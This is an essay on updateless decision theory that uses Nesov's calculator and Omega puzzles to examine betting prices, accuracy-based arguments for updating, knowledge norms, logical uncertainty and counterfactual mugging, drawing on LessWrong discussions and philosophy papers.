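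Diffractor and Vanessa say that infinite rewards can capture any problem of this type, but the mathematics is ugly. They also describe a tidier version with a finite reward, which covers fewer problems. In a single calculator test, the finite version barely works. Suppose a false prediction earns the agent a perfect score of 1 in the worlds where its command exposes the error. If it commands "odd" and the prediction was "even", it gets 0.5 from the "even" side, where the contradiction shows, and 0.005 from the other sheet. Its guaranteed score is 0.505, against 0.50 for commanding "even". Commanding "odd" is still right, but the guarantee is far below the 0.99 that the agent will get from an accurate predictor.

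False predictions are harder to sustain over many tests, because each one has a 50% chance of being exposed. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* studies agents that meet the same problem repeatedly. It includes a theorem that relates the infra-Bayesian optimum to the best policy for the original problem, under a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, this condition excludes problems that depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. It doesn't exclude Nesov's problem, because the display reads "even" half the time.

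## Is the calculator's reading knowledge, or only a reason to bet?

The agent can fill in both test sheets using only the joint probabilities and the rule for where each answer ends up, so it doesn't have to decide whether it knows that Q is Even. But people ordinarily say they know what a calculator has shown them. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill on a phone and gets $84 will say they know the total.

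On the ordinary view they are right, or nearly right. A reliable reading gives you information about the formula, and the formula is the same wherever it appears. You can use the result on a second form or give it to a friend who has no calculator. Suppose Omega had asked what to write on the sheet of a classmate in the same room who had left the question blank. The agent should then say "even", whether or not it follows UDT, because the answer would take effect in worlds where the agent's own display reads "even".

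According to Nesov, the updateless view is that the calculator's reading is "not knowledge", or at most a reason to bet a certain way. He found this view incomplete. He didn't spell out the bets, but they are easy to work out using an older literature on betting and belief.

### What the agent will pay

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that the strength of a belief is how far a person is prepared to act on it, and that bets roughly measure this. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and defined your probability for a claim as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

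Before typing Q into the calculator, the agent should value a ticket on Even at 50 cents. Now add a condition: if the display reads "odd", the bet is off and the seller refunds the price. This is a *called-off bet*. If the price is x, there are three possible results:

- The display reads "even" and Q is Even (0.495): the agent gains 1 − x.
- The display reads "even" and Q is Odd (0.005): the agent loses x.
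- The display reads "odd" (0.5): the agent gets its money back.

The price is fair if the expected gain is zero:

0.495(1 − x) − 0.005x = 0

This gives 0.495 = 0.5x, so x = 0.99.

The agent can agree to this price before it uses the calculator, based only on its prior. If the display then reads "even", the bet stands, and the agent has paid 99 cents for a ticket on Even. An agent that looked first and became 99% sure of Even would pay the same price, but this agent never had to revise a belief.

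Ramsey described someone's degree of belief in one claim given another as roughly the odds at which they would now bet on the first claim, with the bet valid only if the second is true. He added that this may differ from how strongly they would believe the first claim after learning the second, since the news might also change their other opinions. An agent that updates makes sure the two agree, while an updateless agent can act on the conditional degree of belief alone.

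The price of 99 cents is not a matter of temperament, because any other price exposes the agent to a certain loss. Suppose it quotes 90 cents for the called-off ticket and keeps its other prices in line with its prior. A bookmaker can then make three trades:

1. Buy the called-off ticket from the agent for 90 cents.
2. Sell the agent a ticket that pays $1 if Q is Even and the display reads "even". The agent's fair price is 49.5 cents.
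3. Sell the agent a ticket that pays 90 cents if the display reads "odd". The fair price is 45 cents.

Whatever happens, the agent owes on the first ticket exactly what it collects on the other two. But it paid 94.5 cents for those two and received 90 for the first, so it loses 4.5 cents. Philosophers call a set of trades like this a Dutch book.

Under the same prior, the price of a ticket on Even that is called off unless the display reads "odd" is 0.005 / 0.5, or 1 cent. Omega's question about the other sheet is closer to this second bet. The agent can set both prices at once without contradiction. When it sees "even", it learns which bet is in force in its own world, but neither price changes.

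### One display, two prices

If a belief is a readiness to bet, we should be able to infer the agent's belief from its bets. Omega can make that difficult. Suppose the agent sees "even", and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if Q is Even. The agent knows that in any world where the display shows "odd", Omega will predict whether the agent would have bought the ticket after seeing "even" and, if so, will buy the same ticket for it at the same price.

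The purchase now takes effect under both displays. If the agent values money equally in all these worlds, the ticket is worth $0.495 + $0.005 = $0.50 to it. An agent that paid 98 cents because it was 99% sure would lose 48 cents on average under the prior.

| Ticket that pays $1 if Q is Even | Displays under which the bet counts | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before looking, no refund | Both | $0.50 |
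| Off unless the display reads "even" | "even" | $0.99 |
| Off unless the display reads "odd" | "odd" | $0.01 |
| Offered after "even", with Omega copying the purchase | Both | $0.50 |

The agent could therefore pay 99 cents for one ticket on Even and refuse to pay more than 50 cents for another, moments apart and with the same display in front of it. The 99-cent price seems to show what the agent really believes, because that bet takes effect only where the agent is. But betting behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer that bet as the measure of belief.

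Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory, ran into a similar problem when Dai first published UDT. He imagined a coin toss where, on tails, you wake up in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake up in green rooms. If you wake up in a red room and think of yourself as a random copy, you should be almost certain of tails, since hardly any copies see red after heads. But there is exactly one red room either way, so under UDT you should bet as if tails had a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky commented that he did not yet see how to interpret the algorithm's behaviour in epistemic terms, that is, in terms of what the agent believes.

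Armstrong (2017) discusses a related case, Sleeping Beauty, in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Beauty wakes on Monday, and again on Tuesday if a coin toss lands tails. A drug makes her forget the Monday waking, so she can't tell the days apart. When she wakes, should she give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3?

Suppose that at every waking, Sleeping Beauty can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she cares about her total winnings, she gains 1 − x on heads and loses 2x on tails, so the fair price is 1/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she loses only x on tails, and the fair price is 1/2. Bets can't show which probability is correct, because the price also depends on how she values the different wakings. Armstrong thinks that the failure of Dutch books to settle the matter is one of the strongest reasons to think conventional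 probability is the wrong tool for such cases. His own theory, which he describes as a version of UDT for them, chooses a decision without first settling which probability is correct.

The calculator agent is better off than Beauty because it can tell an "even" display from an "odd" one, and nobody disputes the joint probabilities in its table. Its called-off price of 99 cents is not in doubt. Its only difficulty is that several bets on the same claim have different fair prices, so it needs a further reason to call one of those prices its belief.

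### Probability as care

Wei Dai had his own doubts about what a probability measures. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), he considers four answers:

- Only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Worlds are real to different degrees, and probabilities measure how real each one is.
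- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much I care about each one.

Dai objects that all four are arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information, and it is hard to say where that information came from. He leans towards the last answer because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He also thinks it fits the idea that ordinary updating approximates UDT well in most situations.

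The arithmetic stays the same, since an agent multiplies probabilities by utilities anyway and can count the product as care, but the meaning of an observation changes. An agent that sees "even" learns which kind of world it is in, and it can still care as much as before about worlds with an "odd" display. A comment under Nesov's puzzle linked to Dai's post in February 2011, so the idea was available to people arguing about the calculator at the time.

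One of Dai's readers objected that, on this view, a creationist and an atheist would differ only in taste, and asked why people shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as they wish. Dai replied that people don't have such preferences. He asked whether the reader, given a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. The reader agreed that this was a good point, but said they had tried wishful thinking when they were younger and took its failure as evidence about the kind of world they lived in. This response relies on belief again, because the reader is asking which world is theirs.

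Treating probabilities as degrees of care works quite well for the calculator's random errors. There may really be worlds where the circuit works and worlds where it fails, and the agent can care about them in the proportion 99 to 1. This approach is harder to apply to the parity of Q, because one row of the table describes impossible worlds, and the claim that all possible worlds are real doesn't cover those.

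If an agent says it cares equally about the two rows, whether or not they are possible, then working out Q by hand would change its values, which seems a strange way to describe arithmetic. The 0.5 looks much more like uncertainty about Q than a preference. So even if caring can replace belief about the calculator's errors, the agent apparently still needs some ordinary uncertainty about Q.

Dai's readers have not settled the question since. *What Does "Probability" Really Mean?* (2022) reports an impression that many people on LessWrong preferred the caring interpretation, but expresses reservations about it. A later post, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, draws on Dai and others to argue that none of the definitions it considers really works.

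### Scoring a belief by its accuracy

Someone who thinks the agent has a real belief about Q can give that belief a purpose of its own, because a belief can be more or less accurate even if nobody ever bets on it.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, use this idea to defend updating. They give the agent a score that depends on its degrees of belief and on how the world actually is. They then prove that, under certain conditions, replacing the prior with the posterior is the only rule that maximizes the expected score. ("Conditionalisation" is the technical name for this rule.)

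For the calculator, we can use the squared distance from the truth as a penalty, counting Even as 1 and Odd as 0. Let a be the agent's degree of belief in Even after it sees "even", and b its degree of belief after it sees "odd". Judged by the prior, the expected penalty is

0.495(1 − a)² + 0.005a² + 0.005(1 − b)² + 0.495b²

The average penalty is smallest, at 0.0099, when a is 0.99 and b is 0.01. An agent that stayed at 0.5 whatever it saw would have a penalty of 0.25. Updating makes its beliefs far more accurate on average, with no money involved.

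A defender of the betting view can answer that an accuracy score is just another payoff. Dai also scored his urn agent's probabilities, and he treated each prediction as an action like any other. But the urn agent announced its predictions, whereas Greaves and Wallace score the belief itself. That gives a reason to single out 0.99 from the agent's betting prices, because that degree of belief has the highest expected accuracy, under the prior, in the worlds where the agent holds it.

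The last few words of that reason depend on an assumption in the formula, that a appears only in the two terms where the display reads "even". *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out an older argument by Brown that depends on the same assumption. Its proof treats each piece of evidence separately and adds up the results, much like the proof that updating is safe.

The same assumption appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12*, where the theorem is that updating on evidence E minimizes expected inaccuracy, calculated from the original beliefs "in the presence of E". *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) takes as an explicit premise that an agent should maximize its "Evidentially-Truncated" expected utility, which leaves out worlds that the evidence excludes. Leaving out those worlds may well be reasonable as a rule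 for choosing beliefs, but UDT rejects it as a rule for choosing all actions.

To see how much depends on this, imagine an Omega that controls beliefs. Whatever degree of belief the agent forms after "even", Omega makes the person who sees "odd" hold it as well. Now a takes the place of b, and the penalty is

0.5(1 − a)² + 0.5a²

The penalty is smallest at a = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Updating to 0.99 would raise it to about 0.49, so an agent that wanted accurate beliefs in both places should stay at its prior.

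Nesov's Omega, by contrast, only copies a command onto a sheet and leaves everybody's beliefs alone. The accuracy argument therefore applies to the agent's belief, which should be 0.99, but not to the command, which takes effect where the agent doesn't hold that belief. The agent can be 99% sure that Q is Even, not just willing to bet at those odds, and still command "odd".

### If the agent knows, why not write it everywhere?

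Knowledge may differ from strong belief. If the agent *knows* that Q is Even, it seems perverse to have Omega write "odd" on any sheet. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley's principle about knowledge and action turns this into an argument.

Hawthorne and Stanley's *Knowledge and Action* (2008) begins with how people criticize each other's decisions. Suppose you hold a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a first prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that you will lose, so the ticket will pay nothing, so you should take the cent. This reasoning is absurd, and they think the best explanation is that you don't know you will lose.

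They say a choice *depends* on a claim if the best option supposing the claim is true differs from the best option supposing it is false. In such a choice, they hold, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. They also favour a notion of probability on which anything you know has probability 1.

They argue from everyday cases, but applying this to Omega's question is straightforward. The right command depends on whether Q is Even, so if the agent knows that Q is Even, it may treat that as a reason and command "even". And if the known claim has probability 1, there seems to be no reason left to command "odd".

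The quickest reply is that 99% is too low for knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley deny that you know your lottery ticket will lose, even though it has a 99.99% chance of missing the first prize. They also want to keep the principle that you can come to know something by deducing it from several things you know. If the agent knew the parity of each of 100 formulas from this calculator, it could deduce, and so know, that all 100 readings were right, though the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

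This reply weakens if the agent buys a better calculator. Suppose the new one errs once in a million times. Most people would say its reading gives them knowledge, but with a 50/50 prior UDT still favours "odd" on the counterfactual sheet. Besides, the original argument for "even" relied on 99% confidence without assuming knowledge. If 99% confidence is enough reason to write "even" on the agent's own sheet, someone still has to explain why it isn't enough on the counterfactual one.

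Perhaps, then, the agent's knowledge applies only where the event that produced it occurs. The agent knows that Q is Even in the worlds where the display shows "even", and may rely on that knowledge there. This gives the right answer for both sheets. One of Nesov's commenters seems to have had a similar idea, and interpreted considering the counterfactual as rereading the story with "even" and "odd" swapped. In that story, the person with the calculator would be 99% sure of Odd.

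The parity of Q is the same in every world, so the restriction has to apply to how the agent uses its knowledge. But limiting the use of a reading to actions that take effect where the reading occurs only restates the rule for safe updating in terms of knowledge. It describes the correct behaviour without explaining why knowledge should be limited in this way.

The remaining possibility is that the principle is wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz attacks one half of it, the claim that you may act on something *only if* you know it. In his example, Mary acts sensibly although she doesn't know that Fred is to the left. People often can't know which option is best, so they choose one with a good chance of success and little downside. Schwarz is surely right about this, but his objection doesn't affect the argument for "even", which relies on the other half, the claim that you may act on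 something *if* you know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, philosophers typically defend only the half that Schwarz attacks. That half alone would not permit the agent to write "even" anywhere.

Some ordinary cases count against the other half. A juror may know that a defendant is guilty because of a confession that the court has ruled inadmissible. The right verdict depends on guilt, yet the juror should disregard the confession. Courts can have good reason to exclude evidence even if this produces the wrong verdict in some trials, because a rule excluding it gives better results over all the trials it covers. The agent that commands "odd" follows a rule for similar reasons.

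A defender of the principle might say that the juror may still count guilt as a reason, but that a duty outweighs it. The calculator agent has no such duty. It only wants right answers, and if Q is Even with probability 1, "odd" is certain to be wrong. So if knowing something gives it probability 1, and the agent must use what it knows in every decision, a follower of UDT has to deny that the agent knows Q is Even. The conflict disappears if the agent may know something without using it in a particular decision. Hawthorne and Stanley partly allow for this, because their principle concerns what it is appropriate to treat as a reason, and they think requiring people to use everything relevant they know would be too demanding.

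One can also argue from UDT's answer to a conclusion about knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss an earlier principle by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, under which, if you know something, you should rank your options just as you would on the supposition that it is true. On the supposition that Q is Even, "even" is the better command. If "odd" is the better command, as UDT implies, then the agent should rank the options differently, and so doesn't know that Q is Even. This is one way to reach the view that observational knowledge is "not knowledge".

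Awkwardly, the agent can go from passing this test to failing it without learning anything new about Q. It passes while it is only filling in its own sheet, because it ranks "even" first, just as it would if it supposed Q to be Even. It fails when Omega asks about the other sheet. Hawthorne and Stanley complain that Fantl and McGrath's account gets the explanation backwards. They think selling the lottery ticket for a cent is irrational because you don't know that you will lose, not the other way round. The complaint seems fair here too. Omega's question changes what depends on the agent's answer, and it is hard to see how that could take away something the agent knew about arithmetic.

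### Why the result feels known

Nesov's reservation still applies to the betting account, because a list of fair prices doesn't explain why a person who reads "even" feels that the matter is settled. Perhaps this is because people usually remember results without their sources. You remember that the bill came to $84, but forget which phone you used and what was on the screen. A result stored that way is easy to reuse, and this does no harm in ordinary life, where you always reuse it in a world where you saw that screen.

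This would fit Dai's idea that updating is an approximation to UDT that usually works. Armstrong argues similarly about Beauty's situation that duplication and amnesia drugs played no part in human evolution, so nobody should expect good intuitions about them. Omega's question is at least as unfamiliar. If the explanation is right, the feeling of knowing indicates that a result can be used without checking its source again, and people would have the same feeling whether the result came from a display or from their own working.

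Neither Dai nor Armstrong offered this as an answer to Nesov, and it is an untested guess about psychology. It would explain why "even" is tempting, but it wouldn't show that the agent should choose it.

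## Does a proof carry over where a calculator reading does not?

The commenter McAllister asked whether a coin in a sealed box would change the problem. In his version, the test question is whether the coin landed heads, and your scanner, which is right 99% of the time, shows "heads". Omega then asks what to write on the sheet in the worlds where the coin landed as it did here but the scanner showed "tails".

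The numbers are the same as for the calculator, so the answer on the sheet should be "tails". The phrase "as it did here" means that the coin in those worlds landed the same way as the coin here, but it doesn't reveal which way, just as Q has one parity that the agent doesn't know. So the agent shouldn't infer from the coin here being very probably heads that the coin in those worlds is heads too.

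McAllister and Nesov agreed that the two versions have the same answer. Nesov pointed out that you can turn one into the other by putting Q in the box and counting the person who types it into the calculator as part of the scanner. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, made a similar point, saying that if you can open a safe only by solving a mathematical problem, not knowing what is in the safe feels exactly like not knowing the solution.

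McAllister and Nesov differed over which version explains more. McAllister preferred to think of the parity of Q as a physical fact about what certain mechanisms would do if someone ran them. Nesov wanted to express as much of the puzzle as possible in logical statements, so that he could see whether a proof gives any advantage over a calculator reading.

### Worlds that could not exist

A coin can land either way, but Q has only one parity, so half of the probability table describes impossible worlds. Nesov defended counting these worlds by comparing them to the actions an agent considers but will not take.

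The comparison with actions is closer than it looks. In Dai's construction the agent is a program, S, and what S returns on the input "even" is a mathematical fact, like the parity of Q. If S in fact returns "odd", then "S returns 'even'" is false in every world. S still has to work out what would follow from it, or it could never compare the two commands. An agent that refused to reason from impossible suppositions couldn't make decisions at all. (The comparison has a limit. S settles which of its actions is the real one by choosing it, and no choice settles the parity of Q.)

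A commenter called Perplexed accepted that one can suppose the calculator gave a different reading, but not that Q had a different parity. Nesov answered that Omega could still offer control of the worlds where Q is Odd. Perplexed asked whether Omega would have to deliver if there were no such worlds. Nesov explained that Omega is offering to bring something about in every world that fits the description, so if no world fits, Omega keeps its word by doing nothing.

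Suppose Omega made that offer and asked what to write on the sheets in worlds where Q is odd. You would say "odd" even if you were 99% sure that no such worlds exist, because that answer does no harm if they don't exist and is correct if they do.

The probabilities are harder to defend. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it doesn't allow a 50% chance that Q is Even. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued, using the millionth digit of pi as an example, that if the axioms of arithmetic are certain, so is everything that follows from them. Another replied that 50% is consistent with what you know until you have worked out the digit. Both commenters are right, but about different reasoners. The standard theory describes someone who sees every consequence of the axioms at once. The person with the calculator does not,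 and in 2011 nobody had a good theory for that kind of reasoner.

### Counterfactual Proof

Nesov proposed a variant he called "Counterfactual Proof". In it, you have established that Q is even by a method that errs one time in a trillion. Omega asks about the worlds where you had only an old calculator, which is wrong one time in ten, and it showed "odd".

Take the usual 50/50 prior, and assume that which tool you had is unrelated to Q. Among the worlds where you had the old calculator, the "odd" displays have these weights:

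- Q is Even and the calculator slipped: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- Q is Odd and the calculator worked: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

The command "odd" is right with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, so UDT has you overrule a nearly perfect proof in favour of a rather bad calculator. Nesov concluded that knowledge, including logical knowledge, seems to apply only to the event that produced it.

The calculation does not use the figure of one in a trillion. A method a thousand times better would make no difference, because you haven't used it in any of the worlds where Omega will write.

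The answer flips if you have. Suppose Omega asks instead about worlds where you ran the same method, it gave "even", and the old calculator then showed "odd". If the two make their errors independently, the weights are:

- Even: 0.5 × (1 − 10⁻¹²) × 0.1 ≈ 0.05
- Odd: 0.5 × 10⁻¹² × 0.9 = 4.5 × 10⁻¹³

Even is now about 110 billion times as likely as Odd, so the command should be "even". "The case where the calculator showed 'odd'" could describe either set of worlds. Anyone who finds it absurd to trust the calculator over the proof may be picturing the proof on the desk beside the calculator.

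Perplexed described a variant with a theorem prover that has been reliable so far. You type in "Q is even", and the device shows "Working" until it finds an answer, then "Proven" or "Disproven". You plan to give it five minutes and then guess. After four minutes it shows "Proven", and you write "even". Omega asks what to write in the worlds where the device still shows "Working" after five minutes.

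Nesov answered that the sheet should say whatever you would write if you had seen no answer, so it doesn't matter which answer you command. If s is the chance that the device is still working after five minutes, and s is the same for Even and Odd formulas, both answers have a weight of 0.5 × s. If the device were still working on 20% of Even formulas and 40% of Odd ones, "Working" would be evidence for Odd. Even would have a weight of 0.1 and Odd a weight of 0.2, so you should command "odd".

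Perplexed then imagined that a black swan flies in through the window and the device shows "Disproven". Perplexed thought this could only mean that arithmetic was inconsistent, the device was unreliable, or Omega was playing tricks. The list leaves out the possibility that Q is Odd and the device worked, which you would omit only if you took your own "Proven" for granted. Nesov replied that if the device is unreliable in the imagined case, it is unreliable here in the same sense, so the sheet should say "odd".

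### Is all reasoning like a calculator?

In all these variants a device does the reasoning, but McAllister argued that a proof you had carried out yourself would be no different. To find out whether 2 + 2 is even, you might picture two sets of two dots and match them up, or go through a proof from the axioms and check every line. Either way you are relying on your brain, which is also an imperfect calculator. If a counterfactual version of you had got a different answer from their brain, McAllister said, you would still want that answer on their sheet. This makes it unclear what "logical knowledge" is supposed to be.

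His last step needs a qualification. Under UDT, the other sheet should match the other brain only if that brain is more reliable than the prior, just as r had to exceed p for the calculator. For 2 + 2, most people's prior for "even" is far higher than any brain's reliability on a single attempt. If a counterfactual you somehow got "odd", you should still want "even" on their sheet. McAllister could answer that this confidence comes from thousands of earlier sums, which are also brain readings, but he would then need a prior from before you learned any arithmetic.

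Nesov granted the point "in some sense", but said that you have to use some procedure to think about how often a brain or a calculator fails. At that level you simply carry the procedure out, and he said this is where logic resides. He didn't see how to fit the two views together smoothly.

McAllister had already noticed this distinction in UDT. A UDT agent assigns a probability to "Q is Even", but not to "the policy 'odd' has a higher expected utility than the policy 'even'". It just runs that comparison and acts on the result. People outside can ask whether the program does what they meant it to do, but the agent doesn't.

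The agent's own calculation is still exposed to error. Suppose the circuit that compares 0.50 with 0.99 swaps the result once in a thousand times, and that Omega's predictions include those slips. The agent can put this into its model. Aiming for "odd" is then worth

0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.50 ≈ 0.9895

and aiming for "even" is worth about 0.5005. But some circuit has to do this longer sum as well. The agent can add as many layers of doubt as it likes, and it will always run the last one without attaching a probability to it.

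A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* described UDT as relying on a "protected" capacity for inference that observations don't affect. If this protected reasoning is strong enough to work out Q, the parity is part of the prior, and the agent uses it in every world, including those with faulty calculators. UDT treats the result like a calculator reading if the agent works out Q later, even by the same proof. A proof therefore carries over only if the agent has it before choosing a policy.

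### Logical coins

Nesov ran into this problem in 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says that the digit is 8, which is even, and asks the agent for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even.

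The post came out of a discussion in which someone argued that an agent can safely act on its own computation here. According to this argument, an agent that pays only if it computes that the digit is odd wins either way. If the digit is even, it keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent, the simulated agent computes "odd" and pays, and Omega sends the reward.

Nesov replied that this is the wrong simulation. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5, and Omega wants to know what the agent would do if it were even. Omega finds the step in the agent's program that checks the parity, replaces the result with "even", and runs the rest. The altered program doesn't pay, and the agent loses its $10,000.

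With a coin, this operation is easy because the result reaches the agent at a single point, but knowledge about a digit may be spread through the agent's whole program. One reader asked how Omega would compute what somebody would do if 0 were odd, and later concluded that such questions have no objective answer. The answer would depend on how Omega's program performed the operation. Dai suggested that the agent could treat this as uncertainty about its own code. When its parity check returns "odd", either the digit is odd or Omega has tampered with the check in a simulation, so the agent should act as if it didn't know the digit's parity.

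The reader made an exception for an Omega that only asks what you would do if you were *told* that the digit is even. That question has an objective answer, since Omega can run your program with that input. Nesov's calculator problem is of this kind, and so is Counterfactual Proof if a machine supplies the proof. If you do the proof in your head, Omega has no input to change. It has to change your reasoning instead, and it is unclear what the changed reasoning should be.

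Another worry is that Omega, which knows pi, could choose a digit it knows to be even and collect $100 every time. Nesov stipulated that Omega doesn't choose its question with the result in mind. A commenter on the later post proposed enforcing this with a real coin, which Omega would toss to decide whether an even or an odd digit triggers the demand for money. That makes the game fair but brings back the physical chance that Nesov had removed.

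### How much mathematics should come first?

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the agent should keep paying however obvious the digit becomes. Suppose an AI can't compute the millionth digit of pi but has to write a program, P, that can compute it and will play this game on the AI's behalf. The AI only has to decide whether P pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At 50/50 the AI should accept. If the digit is even, P will then pay $100 despite having a proof that it is even, and the AI wants it to. An AI that expects to become as powerful as P should want the same of itself. It seems to need a "logical prior" that never changes, even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

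Several commenters resisted this. One suggested that Omega decide what the agent would have done in the impossible case by checking which has the shorter proof, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" or "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Both have proofs when the digit is odd, because anything follows from a false supposition. For a digit that is hard to compute, the shorter proof will normally come from the agent's program. For something like 1 = 2, a contradiction follows so quickly that both proofs are short and neither reveals anything about the agent. Perhaps, then, a logical fact can only serve as a coin if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have agreed in advance to a bet on 1 = 2, so the agent has no earlier agreement to keep.

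Another commenter concluded that the agent shouldn't pay. When you open a box and find it empty, you learn which possible world you are in, but the worlds where the box is full are still there. A computation reveals something about the whole collection of worlds, because every working calculator in every world would give the same result. UDT assumes that this collection is fixed from the start, and the commenter saw no reason to expect its methods to work while the agent is still finding out what the collection contains.

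This casts some doubt on the agreement between McAllister and Nesov. An agent could update on the mathematical facts it learns but never on physical facts such as coin tosses. For the coin in the box, it would behave like any UDT agent and command "tails". For the calculator, it would raise its probability for Even to 0.99 and then count the worlds with an "odd" display, which is FAWS's method and ends in a tie. For Counterfactual Proof, the agent would be almost certain that Q is Even and would command "even".

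| Case | Weights if the agent never updates | Weights if it updates on mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and scanner | heads 0.005, tails 0.495: "tails" | heads 0.005, tails 0.495: "tails" |
| Calculator | Even 0.005, Odd 0.495: "odd" | Even 0.0099, Odd 0.0099: tie |
| Counterfactual Proof | Even 0.05, Odd 0.45: "odd" | Even 0.1, Odd 9 × 10⁻¹³: "even" |

So the coin and the formula have the same answer only if the agent treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike, as McAllister and Nesov both did. The commenter's view separates them, which preserves the intuition that a proof should carry over. But an agent at 50/50 who foresaw Nesov's test would want to forbid itself to reason this way, because under Nesov's rule for Omega the command "odd" is right on 99 sheets for every one it gets wrong.

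### Work since 2016

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a theory for reasoners who haven't worked everything out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount and using a strategy that takes a reasonable time to compute.

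By this standard, a price of 50 cents for "Q is Even" is reasonable, although Q's parity is fixed. But the standard applies to the long run and allows traders limited profits, so it doesn't guarantee a good price for a particular formula on a particular day.

Logical induction also doesn't determine which day's prices an agent should use as its prior. The price of "Q is Even" might be 50 cents on Monday and nearly $1 on Friday, once the inductor's prices reflect the proof. An agent that uses Friday's price everywhere has updated. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses this problem under the heading "No Updatelessness for Computations". For example, suppose an agent knows a bit that a much more powerful predictor does not, and can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit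 is 0. Before learning the bit, the agent would choose to take the $5 when the bit is 0 in order to get the reward when it is 1. An agent that already knows the bit is 0 sees only a choice between $5 and $10.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post of December 2017, avoids this problem by using two sets of prices. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses it to choose a policy, which specifies what to do with the results of a longer run. With the calculator, the agent would choose a policy while "Q is Even" still traded at 50 cents, and that policy would be to command "odd" after an "even" reading. The method depends on the length of the first run. If the inductor stops too early, it may not have learned enough arithmetic to compare policies sensibly, and if it runs for too long, it works out Q. The post's author doubted that the method offered the insight one would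 want from a real solution.

Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, separates observations you could plan for from those you couldn't, or didn't. You can plan for a calculator display by listing both readings beforehand and writing down a response to each. Working through a proof involves both kinds of observation. You can plan for "I have proved that Q is Even", but you probably can't plan for the unexpected lemma that led to the proof, which may also matter to other decisions.

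*UDT1.01* describes the sequence as an attempt to port UDT to a setting with more limited computation. In such a setting, there is a serious case for waiting. An early plan can't account for things nobody thought of, and *UDT1.01* reports that, under certain assumptions, logical inductors come to favour thinking longer before they decide. Diffractor admits that the interesting philosophy is hidden in those assumptions. In Nesov's test, waiting can hurt, because an agent that first looks and then trusts its new probability everywhere gets 0.50 instead of 0.99. One standard Diffractor sets is that an agent shouldn't do worse than a commitment that uses only plannable information. Commanding "odd" after "even" is such a commitment, so an agent that met the standard would have to do better than 0.50.

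*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies tiling, the question of when an agent will keep its properties over time. Earlier work required agents to prove that their actions met some criterion, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are sound. *Understanding Trust* sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility instead, including several versions of UDT. The calculator agent faces a small case of the same problem while its odds are still 50/50, because it has to decide how far to trust a later self that has looked at a display or finished a proof. It can trust that self completely about that self's own sheet, but about the other sheet only if that self still remembers what the odds were before it looked.

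## Why should an agent care about a sheet in a world that is not its own?

The commenter prase asked why anyone should care what Omega writes in a situation that never happened, and why they shouldn't just tell it "whatever".

An agent that has seen "even" will never see the sheet in the other world, and no examiner in its own world will mark that sheet. The calculations that favour "odd" are based on the assumption, so far undefended, that a right answer there is worth as much as one on the agent's own sheet. Nesov answered prase by linking to a puzzle he had posted two years earlier, in which someone gives up real money for the sake of a world that isn't theirs.

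### Paying for a coin that landed the wrong way

In the coin game of Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs you $100.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay Omega. The coin lands tails in nearly every quantum branch, so you can't count on another branch having received the $10,000. You will never meet Omega again, so you aren't building a reputation. You also couldn't have committed to paying by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused, because you only heard about the game after the coin had landed.

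According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent should pay under UDT and refuse under the two best-known theories in academic philosophy. Those are causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news of it would be. Under both, by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent has already taken into account that the coin landed tails.

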